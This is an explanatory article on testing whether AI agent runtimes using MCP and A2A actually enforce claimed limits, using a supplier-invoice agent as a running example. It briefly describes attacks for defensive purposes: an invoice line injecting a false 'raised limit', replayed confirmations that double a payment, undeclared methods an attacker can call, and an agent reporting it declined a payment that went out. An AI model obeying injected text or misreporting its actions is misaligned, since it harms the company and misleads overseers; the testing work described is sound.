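# Testing AI agent protocol implementations that claim safety boundaries: conformance, enforcement and portability

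## What is being tested when an agent system claims a safety boundary?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by acting through other software, such as by looking up a record, sending an email or paying a bill. The model itself only produces text. A separate program, the agent runtime, runs the model, finds the action requests in its text, passes them on and returns the results to the model. The functions a model can request are its tools. Without tools, as Granados (2026) explains in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, the model can only list steps for the user to carry out by hand, and it has to guess at whatever it cannot see.

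Because an agent's actions go through the runtime, the runtime is the obvious place to limit them. Developers claim that their runtimes hold an agent to certain tools, cap its spending, or restrict what it can pass on to other agents. Each of these is a boundary claim, meaning a claim that an implementation prevents a named kind of action under stated conditions. To test one, somebody takes a specific version and configuration of the software (the implementation under test) and tries to make the forbidden action happen.

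Suppose a company sets up an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent may read and pay invoices, spend up to $500, and create sub-agents (agents that take over part of the work) to a depth of 2. Its authority expires after 60 minutes. The vendor describes this arrangement as "safely limited". Nobody can test that claim as it stands, because it doesn't define what would count as a breach.

### The two protocols

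The invoice agent needs an agreed way to reach the accounts system, and perhaps another to reach agents that other companies run. Two open protocols cover these jobs.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the protocol under the Linux Foundation, describes three participants. The host is the application the user works with, the server is the program that offers tools and data, and the client is a component inside the host that connects to one server. The client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a format in which each request names a method and supplies its parameters.

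The current version of MCP is named 2026-07-28, after its release date. In the sample tool call in its release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the method and the tool's name also appear in two HTTP headers, so that a gateway between client and server can allow or refuse the call without opening the message body. For the invoice agent, a gateway that reads only the headers could distinguish a payment from a deletion, but not a payment of $40 from one of $40,000, because the amount is in the body with the other arguments.

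The same version removed sessions. Earlier versions began with a handshake, and an identifier then linked later requests. Now each request is independent, and a server that needs to keep state between calls issues a handle that comes back to it as an ordinary tool argument, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Enforcing a $500 total requires keeping a running sum between calls. If that sum is tied to a handle that the model passes back, a tester will want to know what happens when the model drops the handle or asks for a new one.

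Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) defines A2A as an open standard that lets agents from different vendors discover each other, delegate tasks and exchange results over HTTP. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of its abilities and how to reach it; another agent reads the card and sends a task. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical layer, connecting an agent to its tools, and A2A as the horizontal layer, connecting agents to each other. The stable version of A2A, 1.0, dates from March 2026. It is unclear how widely A2A is used. The A2A project counts more than 150 organisations as backers, while Rijo reports that 5 out of 22 AI firms use it. Sub-agents within a single runtime may not need A2A at all.

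Both protocols are still changing, which affects how long a test result stays valid. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version, with releases every six months after that. Earlier changes have already affected testing. For example, *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) checks several agent protocols against a list of principles, one of which is that credentials must expire when a session closes. That paper predates the July release, and MCP now has no protocol-level session to close, so a test of that principle would need another trigger.

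### Requirement words, oracles and negative tests

Protocol specifications mark obligations with a few capitalised words, which Scott Bradner defined in 1997 in RFC 2119, an Internet Engineering Task Force memo. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks an option. In the Model Context Protocol specification, for example, every implementation MUST support the base protocol, versioning and message patterns, and MAY add other components as its application needs them.

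A later memo, RFC 8174, settled that the words carry their special meaning only when capitalised. The November 2025 version of the specification uses a lowercase "must" in its statement that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before exposing user data to servers" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). For a conformance tester, this is closer to a statement of principle than to the firm duty a reader would take it for, and Zheng and Zhang accordingly list consent in MCP among the recommended properties.

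Zheng and Zhang distinguish four kinds of finding that people often report under the one word "violation". Breaking a MUST is non-conformance, and missing a SHOULD is a hardening gap. A design gap is the absence of any rule on a matter that affects security, and a structural gap is a whole layer that is missing or too thin. An implementation could let the invoice agent work all day, delegate powers it never held and spend $5,000, and a conformance tester might have no MUST to cite against it. Token expiry was a SHOULD in the MCP text that Zheng and Zhang examined, and they found no rule in A2A on how much authority an agent may delegate. Neither protocol, judging by its published outline, has anything like a budget.

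A requirement also needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether an observed result counts as a pass. Some requirements nearly state the rule themselves. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that under A2A 1.0 a client must send a header with the version number on every request, and that a missing header means version 0.3. A tester can record the client's requests and look for the header, and two testers would hardly disagree about the result. The rule is less clear for a requirement that Zheng and Zhang quote from MCP, that servers "MUST sanitize tool outputs". They report that the reference software did no sanitising at all, so it clearly fails. If it had done some, the verdict would be much harder, because a tool's output is often ordinary prose and the word "sanitize" alone does not settle which sentences must be removed.

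A positive test checks that a permitted action works, and a negative test checks that the implementation refuses a forbidden one. An authorization rule in the current MCP version can be tested both ways. When a client logs in to a protected service, an authorization server sends it a one-time code, which the client exchanges for access. The server should include a field that identifies it as the issuer, and the client must check that field before using the code; otherwise an attacker could make the client confuse two servers. The positive test supplies the correct issuer and passes if the login succeeds, while the negative test supplies a wrong one and passes if the client stops. Neither test is enough alone; for example, a client that can never log in would pass the negative test.

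### Four activities that share the word "testing"

Conformance testing, which compares one implementation with a specification, is much older than AI agents. ISO/IEC 9646, a 1990s standard for testing network protocols, gave it the term "implementation under test", a form on which suppliers declare which optional features their product has, and three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. The declaration keeps testers from failing a product for lacking an optional feature and helps them catch a product that lacks a feature it claims. Model Context Protocol (MCP) and A2A each have an official conformance suite, and MCP reports a 100% pass rate for its Ruby software kit.

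Interoperability testing checks that two implementations can work together. Conformance makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* notes that version 1.0 of A2A changed how messages express the state of a task, so "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING". An agent on the old version and an agent on the new one can each follow their own specification and still misread each other. For the official A2A kit for Java, Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* lists a conformance kit and a separate kit for testing interoperability across programming languages.

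Security testing adds an adversary. A conformance suite mostly sends messages that a specification's designers expected, plus some malformed ones. An attacker looks for cases they overlooked, and can put the attack in the content of a well-formed message. For example, a supplier's invoice might include a line telling the agent that the finance department has raised its limit, which no rule about message format would catch.

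Certification is a third party's statement, based on tests or audits, that something meets stated requirements. A reader has to check what the certificate covers. The first official MCP certification, which launched in September 2026, covers people. According to ITmedia's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域*, a Japanese trade report, it is a supervised multiple-choice exam that costs $250 and tests a candidate's knowledge of the protocol. An engineer who passes may well build better software, but the exam does not test that software.

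### The properties under test

A boundary claim can go wrong in several places, and it helps to keep three properties separate.

An implementation has capability conformance when it does what its protocol and its own declared features require. If the invoice runtime declares support for MCP 2026-07-28, it should send and accept the messages of that version.

Governance fidelity is the degree to which a runtime enforces the policy it claims to enforce. The term is a working label, since the property has no settled name. The runtime is tested against the operator's policy, here the four limits on the invoice agent, and the protocol may add nothing to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses its own working term, "action control", for governing what an agent may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do at the moment it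 acts. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a specification from a group of firms that includes AMD, Intel and Microsoft, uses hardware to produce a signed record of the software, the policy and the tool use in a run, according to ITmedia's *AIエージェントの監査証拠を標準化 特定クラウドに依存しないオープン仕様「TRACE」*. These ideas overlap but are not the same. A trustworthy record that a policy was in place is good evidence of enforcement, but the policy itself could still have gaps.

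An agent's data is portable if it can move to another implementation with its meaning and restrictions intact. Suppose the company moves the invoice agent to a new runtime 50 minutes into its one-hour limit. If the old runtime exported the limit as "60 minutes" rather than as a clock time, the new one may start the hour again, even though both runtimes enforce the limit as it was given to them.

### Limits in code and limits in the prompt

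A developer can hold the invoice agent to $500 in two different ways. One is to write the limit into the runtime, a gateway or the payment service, so that a program compares each payment with the remaining budget before any money moves. The other is to tell the model in its instructions never to spend more than $500, and rely on it to comply. Many systems could do both. The two methods may look alike from the outside, since the agent declines to pay in either case.

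A check in code compares two numbers, whatever the model has read. If the limit is only an instruction in the prompt, other text, such as the invoice's line about a raised limit, can lead the model to ignore it. Zheng and Zhang describe the behaviour of a language model here as "probabilistic, not deterministic". Runtimes commonly have the model draw each next word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same invoice can lead to a refusal in one run and a payment in another.

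One trial is therefore weak evidence about a limit that depends on the model obeying it. If the model has a chance *p* of breaking the limit on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a breach rate of 1%, a tester who tries 20 times will see no breach about 82% of the time, yet a company that then receives 1,000 such invoices should expect around ten breaches. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 gives the usual 95% upper limit on *p* after *n* attempts without a breach, which is roughly 3/*n*. So 20 clean trials are compatible with a breach rate as high as about 14%, and it takes some 300 to bring that limit down to 1%.

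Even this calculation favors the system under test. It holds only if future invoices resemble those in the trials, and an attacker who studies the system will pick ones that don't.

Limits in code also need testing, but in a different way. Sending the same $600 payment 300 times to a simple comparison is mostly a waste of effort. The tester learns more by varying the circumstances, for example by sending two payments at the same instant, using another currency, or trying a route to the payment service that avoids the check.

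### Four claims about the invoice agent

Rewriting "the agent is safely limited" requires deciding whether the $500 limit applies to each payment, to each agent, or to the combined spending of the agent and its sub-agents. If each agent gets its own $500 and may create three sub-agents, a depth of 2 allows 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents to spend $6,500 in total. The company surely meant a shared total, which also fits attenuation, the rule that delegated authority may shrink at each step but never grow.

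In the claims below, which follow that reading, the invoice agent is at depth 0 and time is measured from when the company grants the authority. Each claim applies to a named version and configuration of the runtime.

| Claim | A test that should succeed | A test that should meet a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The runtime lets the agent and its sub-agents read invoices, pay invoices and create sub-agents, and blocks every other tool. | The agent reads an invoice. | The agent tries to change a supplier's bank details. |
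| Payments by the agent and all its sub-agents never exceed $500 in total. | Payments reach exactly $500.00. | A sub-agent tries to pay one cent more. |
| The runtime creates sub-agents at depths 1 and 2 and at no greater depth. | A sub-agent at depth 1 creates one at depth 2. | A sub-agent at depth 2 tries to create another. |
| From 60 minutes after the grant, the runtime refuses every new call by the agent or its sub-agents. | The agent pays an invoice at minute 59. | A sub-agent that started at minute 59 tries to pay at minute 61. |

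Other readings would be defensible. For instance, the fourth claim lets a payment that began at minute 59 finish at minute 61, but a stricter company might want the runtime to cancel it. The tester needs the company to choose a reading before the test, because otherwise whoever reads the log afterwards will choose one.

The oracle also has to use the right evidence, which for the spending claim is the payment service's own ledger. The agent may report that it declined to pay even though a payment went out. An empty ledger doesn't prove that the boundary held either, because the payment service might have been offline. The tester needs to see a permitted payment go through in the same set-up shortly before the forbidden one fails.

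## Does the implementation follow the protocol it names?

The vendor of the invoice runtime says the runtime supports MCP 2026-07-28. This is the easiest of the vendor's claims to check because MCP's maintainers publish a conformance suite that anyone can run. They also keep a public record of which rules in the specification have a test. A buyer needs both because the suite's score doesn't reflect rules that have no test.

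### How the MCP suite runs a test

The suite mainly tests software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build MCP clients and servers. Its core is a harness, a program that exchanges messages with the client or server under test. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* describes the steps. To test a client, the harness starts a small server for one scenario, launches the client with that server's address, and records the messages between them. To test a server, it connects as a client, sends requests, and records the replies. In both cases, it then compares the recorded traffic with the specification and writes the result of each check to a file.

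A scenario is a stretch of interaction, such as calling a tool or logging in to a protected service, and each check within it tests a single rule. In *AGENTS.md*, a set of rules for contributors, Model Context Protocol's maintainers ask for few scenarios with many checks in each. Breaking a MUST in the specification counts as a failure and missing a SHOULD counts as a warning, although the automated runs treat warnings as failures too.

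Contributors also have to supply a deliberately broken implementation with each new scenario and show that the check catches it. Otherwise, if every SDK passed a check, nobody could tell whether the check was capable of failing.

An SDK under development may fail some scenarios for months, but its developers still want to notice when something new breaks. They can list the known failures in a baseline file, and the harness checks each result against that list.

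| Scenario result | In the baseline? | Outcome of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Yes | Success, because the developers expected the failure |
| Fails | No | Failure, because something new has broken |
| Passes | Yes | Failure, until the developers delete the outdated entry |
| Passes | No | Success |

A green mark on a project's page may therefore show only that nothing has got worse. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* summarises an audit of 19 August 2026 in which the official PHP SDK passed all 67 server scenarios but only 10 of the 50 client scenarios. Of the 40 failures, 38 concerned OAuth, the standard by which a client gets permission to use a protected service, and the developers had declared those 38 in their baseline files. The invoice runtime is a client of the accounts system, so if its vendor had built it on this SDK and advertised "100% server conformance",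 the figure would be true but irrelevant to the invoice agent.

To test an SDK, the harness also needs a program to connect to, usually one written for the purpose. Model Context Protocol's original tier proposal included an example server for each SDK. Plain's *MCP Conformance Testing* describes a minimal server for a web framework, with tools called "test_simple_text" and "test_error_handling", which starts for the run and shuts down afterwards. A pass shows that the library can behave correctly when its own developers use it. The invoice vendor may have changed a default or wrapped the library badly, so the company should ask for a run against the invoice runtime itself. The suite's rules allow any implementation to run it and report a percentage.

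### What the percentage counts

MCP's maintainers sort the official SDKs into three tiers under Specification Enhancement Proposal 1730 (SEP-1730). Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a 100% pass rate on conformance tests for Tier 1 and 80% for Tier 2, with no minimum for Tier 3, which covers experimental or partial SDKs. A Tier 1 team must also sort new issues within two business days and resolve critical bugs, including serious security holes, within seven days. An SDK's maintainers first assess their own work and publish the evidence, and then the SDK Working Group decides the tier.

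The pass rate covers only "applicable required tests". The denominator leaves out

- tests for specification versions other than the one the SDK targets,
- tests that the maintainers have marked as pending or skipped,
- tests for experimental features,
- tests for compatibility with older versions, unless the SDK claims to support them, and
- tests under dispute.

Each of these has a good reason behind it. A disputed test may be wrong, for example, and the specification's text prevails wherever the two disagree. But the dispute procedure sets no deadline, so a rule can go unscored for as long as the dispute lasts.

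A run recorded in *Conformance evidence*, a document from the Hex package repository, shows how much a pass rate can depend on which scenarios are counted. The harness selected 50 scenarios for the July 2026 version and scored 37, all of which passed. Of the 13 unscored scenarios, 4 passed and 9 failed, yet the command reported success without any baseline file. The pass rate was therefore 100% (37/37) for scored scenarios and 82% (41/50) for all selected scenarios. The higher figure is fairer here because all nine failures concerned Tasks, an extension for long-running work that no tier requires and that this package switches off. A company whose agent depends on long-running work would still want to know about those failures.

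The 80% threshold takes no account of which tests fail. With 50 client scenarios, as in the PHP audit, an SDK could miss ten and still meet the conformance bar for Tier 2. In that audit 39 of the 50 concerned authorization, so the ten could easily include the issuer check described earlier. (Outside authorization the PHP client did fairly well, with 9 passes out of 11.)

Tier labels can also be out of date. An SDK may lose its tier if tests on its latest stable release fail continuously for four weeks. Any failing test is enough for a Tier 1 SDK, while more than 20% must fail for a Tier 2 SDK. Even then, the working group decides whether to demote it. A Tier 1 SDK can therefore keep its label for most of a month with a broken login check. The published results for each official SDK come from its default branch, the code its developers are working on, which may differ from the release the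 invoice vendor installed. A buyer should ask for the SDK version, the suite version and the date of the run.

### How a rule gets a test

For more than a year after MCP's release, nothing kept its conformance suite up to date with the specification. Developers built new features from their English descriptions, and the tests came later or never. Some of the late tests showed that two supposedly compliant SDKs behaved differently. According to MCP's SEP-2484, an SDK could be "100% compliant" while missing major features.

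Under SEP-2484, dated 27 March 2026 in the Model Context Protocol's index of proposals, a proposal that changes observable behaviour must meet three conditions before it can become final. Contributors must have merged a test scenario for it, the scenario must pass against a reference implementation, and a traceability file must have a row for every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT. Each row names either a check or a reason for having none. The proposal's sponsor, a maintainer who steers it through review, confirms that no row is missing, and the test suite's maintainers review the test code. The rule is now part of the protocol's *SEP Guidelines*.

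This helps readers interpret a score, because the exclusions are recorded. A proposal with ten MUSTs and eight exclusions quickly looks suspicious, and under SEP-2484, sponsors should push back if the author seems to have stopped early. Model Context Protocol's *new-sep*, a set of instructions for an AI coding assistant that drafts these files, also forbids the assistant to exclude any requirement without a person's approval.

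The file allows two kinds of exclusion. The first is a framework gap, where a tester could observe the behaviour but the suite does not yet support the test. Rows of this kind should link to an open issue. For example, the suite has no harness for clients that talk to a server process on the same machine, so six rules of one proposal go unchecked. The second kind covers behaviour that no peer can observe from the messages. For example, one rule requires clients to keep refresh tokens (credentials that obtain further credentials) confidential in storage, which the harness cannot test because it can detect the token in transit but has no access to the client's disk.

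Under SEP-2484, a proposal needs no test scenario if peers can't observe any of its requirements. Security recommendations that describe "implementation hardening rather than wire-level requirements" are also exempt, so they may never be tested. Zheng and Zhang's AgentRFC classifies a missed SHOULD as a hardening gap, which lets its findings at least include failures to follow such advice. SEP-2484 adds no security coverage beyond what a proposal's own MUSTs call for, and it doesn't apply to proposals that were final before it took effect.

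These exemptions are defensible. Guessing at a server's internal state from its messages would produce false verdicts, and maintainers would stop trusting the suite. But much of what keeps an agent within its limits happens inside a program, including where it stores credentials, whether it keeps users' data separate, and whether it stops working when someone cancels. A suite that checks only messages will systematically miss this.

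"Unobservable" here means only that a peer on the connection cannot observe the effect. MCP requires a server to treat a closed response stream as a cancellation. The traceability file excludes this rule on the grounds that no channel remains for observing the effect once the stream has closed. But the invoice company's tester can close the stream halfway through a payment and check the payment service's ledger to see whether the money moved.

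### A perfect score with an untested safety rule

*Conformance Coverage*, a report published by the developer of the third-party SDK mcpkit, combines the official traceability record with the SDK's own results. Its table lists twelve proposals, which together have 79 requirements with a check, 78 exclusions and 2 requirements that still lack their planned check. At least 18 of the exclusions are harmless, because a later change made ten rules unnecessary and eight others moved to the Tasks extension. Without those 18, the suite has checks for 79 of 141 requirements, or 56%.

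mcpkit itself passes all 30 server scenarios in the report. The client line reads 0/0, so the run covered no client scenarios at all. The coverage table answers a separate question, namely whether the official suite has a check for each requirement, and a "pass" there is no evidence about mcpkit's behaviour.

The proposal SEP-2322 shows how a safety rule can be lost. It governs what happens when a server needs an answer in the middle of a call. Suppose the accounts system needs confirmation before paying $400. It replies with a question and data called requestState, which the client sends back with the answer. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that this lets any copy of the server resume the exchange. It also means that the server's data about a pending payment passes through the client, which could alter or reuse it.

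SEP-2322 has 33 listed requirements. Setting aside the eight that moved to Tasks leaves 25, of which 17 have a check and eight do not. For an SDK that passes everything, counting each requirement once:

- pass rate = 17 / 17 = 100%
- share of requirements with a check = 17 / 25 = 68%

(The official tier figures count scenarios rather than requirements, but an excluded rule is missing from them in the same way.)

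One of the 17 checks tests whether a server refuses an altered requestState. The eight exclusions include the rule that a server MUST enforce single use of any requestState that may be used only once. The recorded reason for excluding it is that the harness cannot determine which servers need single use.

Suppose an accounts system signs each requestState and verifies the signature when the data comes back. When the harness alters the data, the signature no longer matches, so the server rejects it and the check passes. But if a faulty or malicious client sends the same genuine confirmation twice, the signature is valid both times, because it detects changes to the data, not reuse. Unless something else catches the reuse, the system pays $800 on a single confirmation for $400 and still has a conformance score of 100%.

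The company's own tester could find this in minutes by sending one confirmation twice and checking the ledger. The tester knows that a payment approval is good for only one payment, and a general harness does not include that information. Other exclusions in the same record are also worth testing this way. One forbids caches from serving the same stored response under different access rights, and another requires servers to apply proper access controls.

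The suite still has some use for security. Carleton's conference talk on it, *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*, counts simulated attacks among its benefits, and the record partly supports this. Six checks deal with the issuer field alone, including the case where an expected issuer is missing. A pass is decent evidence that the SDK handles those particular attacks correctly.

### What the A2A kit takes from the Agent Card

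A2A's official test suite, the Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK), tests one implementation at a time. A separate Integration Test Kit tests whether SDKs work together. A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)*, written for protocol version 0.3.0, divides the TCK's tests into five groups.

| Group | When it applies | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Always | The implementation is not A2A compliant |
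| Capabilities | When the Agent Card declares the feature | The card advertises something that does not work |
| Transport equivalence | When the card declares several transports | The agent behaves differently depending on how a client connects |
| Quality | Optional | Possible trouble in production, such as with many requests at once |
| Features | Optional | An optional convenience is missing |

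The Agent Card thus serves the same purpose as the supplier's declaration in the older ISO standard. The kit reads the card, which lists features such as whether the agent supports streaming (sending a result piece by piece) or push notifications (reporting progress on a long task to an address that the client supplies). The kit makes the streaming tests compulsory if the card declares streaming and skips them otherwise. SkillsMP carries instructions for a newer edition of the kit, which also starts from the card and ties its tests to numbered requirements.

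The kit assigns one of four levels. "Mandatory", the lowest passing level, requires an agent to pass every mandatory test. "Recommended", which the project describes as production-ready, also requires it to pass 85% of capability tests and 75% of quality tests. An agent can therefore reach the production-ready level while failing up to 15% of its capability tests, even though the kit classes those tests as compulsory for any feature the agent's card declares. The top level requires passing 95% of capability tests, 90% of quality tests and 80% of feature tests.

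A result may also cover only one of the transports, the alternative message formats an A2A agent can use. In January, ishymko (2026), a contributor to the official Python SDK, added the kit's mandatory and capability tests to that project. The tests ran only over JSON-RPC because the other two transports were failing.

Selecting tests by declaration misses features that are present but undeclared. Suppose the invoice agent's code supports push notifications, but its card says it doesn't. The kit sends no push-notification requests, so it finds nothing wrong. An attacker can ignore the card and call the standard method by name. If the agent accepts the call, it may send notifications about the company's payments to an address the attacker chose.

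When declarations determine which tests run, an agent can even raise its score by declaring less. Say that 20 capability tests apply to an agent, and that it fails the four on push notifications. Its score is 16/20, or 80%, short of the "Recommended" level. If the developers then change one word in the card to stop declaring push notifications, the kit skips those four tests. The score becomes 16/16 if skipped tests don't count, even though the faulty code is still there. MCP has a milder version of this problem, since an SDK that accepts old-style connections is tested on them only if it claims legacy support.

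A negative test deals with this fairly well. The tester calls every optional method that the card does not declare and requires a refusal each time. This is practical because the protocol fixes the method names. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists only four kinds of optional capability in a version 1.0 card: streaming, push notifications, an extended card for authenticated clients, and extensions. Extensions are harder to test because anyone can define one. To find an undeclared extension or a private debugging route, the tester needs the source code or the running configuration.

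### What a survey of Agent Cards found

Conformance kits mostly test software whose developers chose to run them. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) instead examined what companies publish. Lane requested an Agent Card from every host named in APIs.io, a catalogue of programming interfaces, at both the current standard address and the one A2A used before version 0.3.

Of the 22,341 hosts, 20,185 answered. Cards came from 65 providers. Ten cards passed every structural check, 14 missed something minor, and 41 failed a hard requirement. Lane gives the adoption rate as 0.29%, which is 65 divided by the total number of hosts, including the 2,156 that never answered. The figure is rough in any case, because one provider may have separate hosts for its website, documentation and developer portal.

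Some of the defects are clear. Fifteen cards were published only at the old address, where a current client won't look. Twelve described their skills in the wrong format, and some gave their capabilities as a list where the protocol requires a structured object. Lane blames the lack of feedback more than the providers, many of whom had no validator to check their cards.

The count of ten passes is less reliable because the survey seems to test cards against a mix of two protocol versions. Lane names A2A 1.0.0 as the standard, but he counts it as an error when a card has "supportedInterfaces" instead of "additionalInterfaces". According to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, version 1.0 merged "additionalInterfaces" and "preferredTransport" into "supportedInterfaces" and moved the protocol version from the top of the card into each interface entry. Microsoft's developer documentation shows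 a card in the newer format, and Quarkus describes the same change in the Java SDK.

A correct 1.0 card would therefore fail Lane's check, and the ten that passed probably follow the older layout. Pydantic's card, one of the ten, uses "preferredTransport". Lane also reports that 40 cards declare no protocol version and eight have no address for the agent, but some of these may have the information where version 1.0 puts it. He doesn't say how many cards failed for such reasons alone, so the published numbers aren't enough to correct the split of 10, 14 and 41. According to *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a client for version 0.3 can't parse a 1.0 card either, so a card is valid only for a particular version.

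Even with the right oracle, a structural check examines only the card and doesn't test the agent. At least two of the ten passing cards, those of Pydantic and the live-music archive Phish.in, point to an MCP endpoint, where a client that expects A2A would presumably fail. A well-formed card can also have a dead address, list skills that don't work, or describe a login that the agent doesn't enforce.

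Finding those faults requires sending the agent a request. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* recommends sending a minimal message to the address in the card, then connecting from a second A2A client and getting at least one skill to work from start to finish. The sample request needs checking against the protocol version because it uses the method name "message/send", which version 1.0 replaced with "SendMessage". An agent that supports only 1.0 could therefore fail the test despite following its specification.

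## How is a safety claim turned into a test?

A tester can find a dead address or a missing login by sending a single message. The invoice company's limits are harder to test, because a claim such as "the runtime refuses every new call after 60 minutes" must hold for every order in which the agent and its sub-agents could act and the time limit could expire. A tester can try only a few of those orders by hand, and the developers probably thought of the same ones.

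Zheng and Zhang automate part of this search. AgentConform, the tool in their March 2026 AgentRFC paper, turns the text of a protocol specification into a mathematical model, searches the model for a sequence of steps that breaks a security rule, then tries the same sequence on real software. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a similar tool called AgentThread. The June paper appears to be the fuller version promised in the March preprint, since it has the same first two authors and the same method.

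### From sentences to records

Zheng and Zhang start by working manually through everything that defines a protocol: prose, message schemas, diagrams, examples and reference software. These sources can conflict, so they rank them, with the specification's requirements first and informal conventions last. They record conflicts as ambiguities instead of silently choosing one source.

They then extract every clause that affects behaviour, safety, authority or trust. For MCP this produced 37 clauses from eight documents. For each clause they record a link to its source, the party it binds and its strength (MUST, SHOULD, MAY or "not specified"). The file that SEP-2484 requires for MCP also links requirements to checks, but it has no place to record a rule that the specification lacks.

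Next, the clauses become records of possible steps. Each record lists who acts, what triggers the step, what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. It also labels the step as a protocol step, which the specification permits; an environment step, such as a token expiring, which happens without malice; or an adversary step, which an attacker takes. If a failure involves no adversary step, the system can break its rule in ordinary use.

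Turning English into records takes judgement, which people had to supply in the March version. In AgentThread, software proposes many of the records, and a validator rejects any clause whose supposed source text isn't in the document. This catches invented clauses, but the software can still misread genuine ones.

### A model of the 60-minute limit

The records are the input to a model written in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A state is the value of every variable at one moment. The model has the form `Init ∧ □[Next]_vars`, which means that the system starts in a state satisfying *Init* and that every step either follows *Next* (the list of permitted steps) or changes nothing.

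The invoice agent's expiry makes a small example. Let *t* be the number of minutes since the company granted the authority, *e* the minute at which a sub-agent's own authority runs out, and *c* the minute of the last call that the runtime accepted. At the start, *t* and *c* are 0 and there is no sub-agent. Three steps are possible:

- The clock advances, so *t* becomes *t* + 1.
- While *t* < 60, the agent can create a sub-agent. The runtime gives it a full hour of its own, so *e* becomes *t* + 60.
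- While *t* < *e*, the runtime accepts calls from the sub-agent, and *c* becomes *t*.

The claim to check is that *c* < 60. This is an invariant, a statement that must be true in every state the system can reach. A model-checking program called TLC checks every reachable state within the bounds the modeller sets. Here it could report this sequence: the clock reaches 59, the agent creates a sub-agent whose authority lasts until minute 119, the clock reaches 60, and the runtime accepts a call. That call makes *c* equal to 60, so the invariant is false.

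A sequence like this is a counterexample. This one contains no adversary step, so an honest agent could exceed the hour by accident. If the second step instead set *e* to 60, the sub-agent would inherit its parent's deadline and TLC would report no violation. TLC stops at the first failure, so Zheng and Zhang run it separately for each invariant.

AgentRFC has 11 principles, ranging from verifiable identity to complete audit records. One of them, delegation monotonicity, is another name for attenuation. In symbols:

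∀ a, b ∈ Agents: a ≠ b ⇒ delegation[a][b] ⊆ original_caps[a]

Under this formula, any agent *a* may delegate to a different agent *b* only powers that *a* originally held. Suppose the invoice agent, which can read and pay invoices, gave a sub-agent the power to change suppliers' bank details. That power would be in the set on the left but not in the set on the right, so TLC would report that state. The formula compares sets of powers but doesn't add up money, so it would not catch sub-agents that each get their own $500.

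Some of the other formulas also cover less than their descriptions suggest. The audit principle requires every operation to produce a corresponding record, but its formula only requires audit_count ≥ msg_count. A runtime that logged one payment twice and another not at all would satisfy the formula.

As noted earlier, the rule that credentials must end with their session can no longer be triggered in the current version of MCP. A model checker wouldn't reveal this, because if no session ever closes in the model, the rule's formula is true in every state, even if credentials last forever. Anyone who reuses these principles should check that the condition that triggers each rule can still occur.

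### When a broken rule is a protocol violation

An invariant can come from the specification or from the testers. AgentRFC labels each invariant by its origin, and this distinction leads to the four kinds of finding described earlier. Non-conformance and hardening gaps concern rules or advice in the specification, while design gaps and structural gaps concern rules that Zheng and Zhang added.

Delegation in A2A shows why the label matters. In the counterexample that Zheng and colleagues describe, one agent delegates a power, and an attacker then passes it on beyond what the receiving agent was entitled to. No step breaks an A2A rule, because A2A has no rule on how much authority an agent may delegate. A developer who received a non-conformance report about this could correctly reply that the software follows the specification, even though the company using it is still exposed. Zheng and Zhang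 recommend treating such a finding as a feature request or a contribution to the specification.

A total that mixes these labels is easy to misread. Zheng and colleagues confirmed nine failures in the MCP and A2A software, but by their labels only one is a protocol violation, because it breaks a MUST (the rule that MCP servers sanitise tool outputs). Three others miss a recommendation, and five break rules that Zheng and colleagues added.

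Testers also need to diagnose a counterexample, because the fault may lie in the specification, the software or the model. The expiry example could lead to any of the verdicts that both papers use.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example with the 60-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Specification failure | The specification allows the unsafe sequence. | No rule covers when a sub-agent's authority expires. |
| Implementation failure | The specification forbids the sequence, but the software allows it. | Sub-agents must inherit the deadline, but the runtime gives them a new hour. |
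| Failure of both | The specification is weak and the software is unsafe too. | There is no rule, and the runtime gives sub-agents a new hour. |
| Model failure | The model includes an assumption that the sources don't support. | The model lets a sub-agent act before anyone has created it. |
| Ambiguity failure | The sources allow more than one reading. | The 60 minutes could run from the grant or from the agent's first call. |

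The verdict determines who has to fix the problem, so a wrong verdict can assign the work to the wrong people. Zheng and colleagues put the missing sanitising in MCP under "both". By their own definitions it belongs under "implementation", since the specification already contains the rule and only the SDK needs to change.

### Trying the sequence on real software

A counterexample shows only that the model allows a violation. To find out whether real software allows it too, a developer writes an adapter that translates each model step into a software call. Zheng and Zhang's MCP adapter handles seven protocol actions and their A2A adapter handles six. AgentConform replays the steps in order and then checks the invariant. The record that produced the invariant also supplies the test oracle, so a tester can trace a failed test to the sentence it is based on, or find that no such sentence exists.

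For the invoice runtime, the replay would set the clock to minute 59, create a sub-agent, move the clock to minute 60 and try a payment. The payment service's ledger would show whether the runtime has the fault the modeller assumed.

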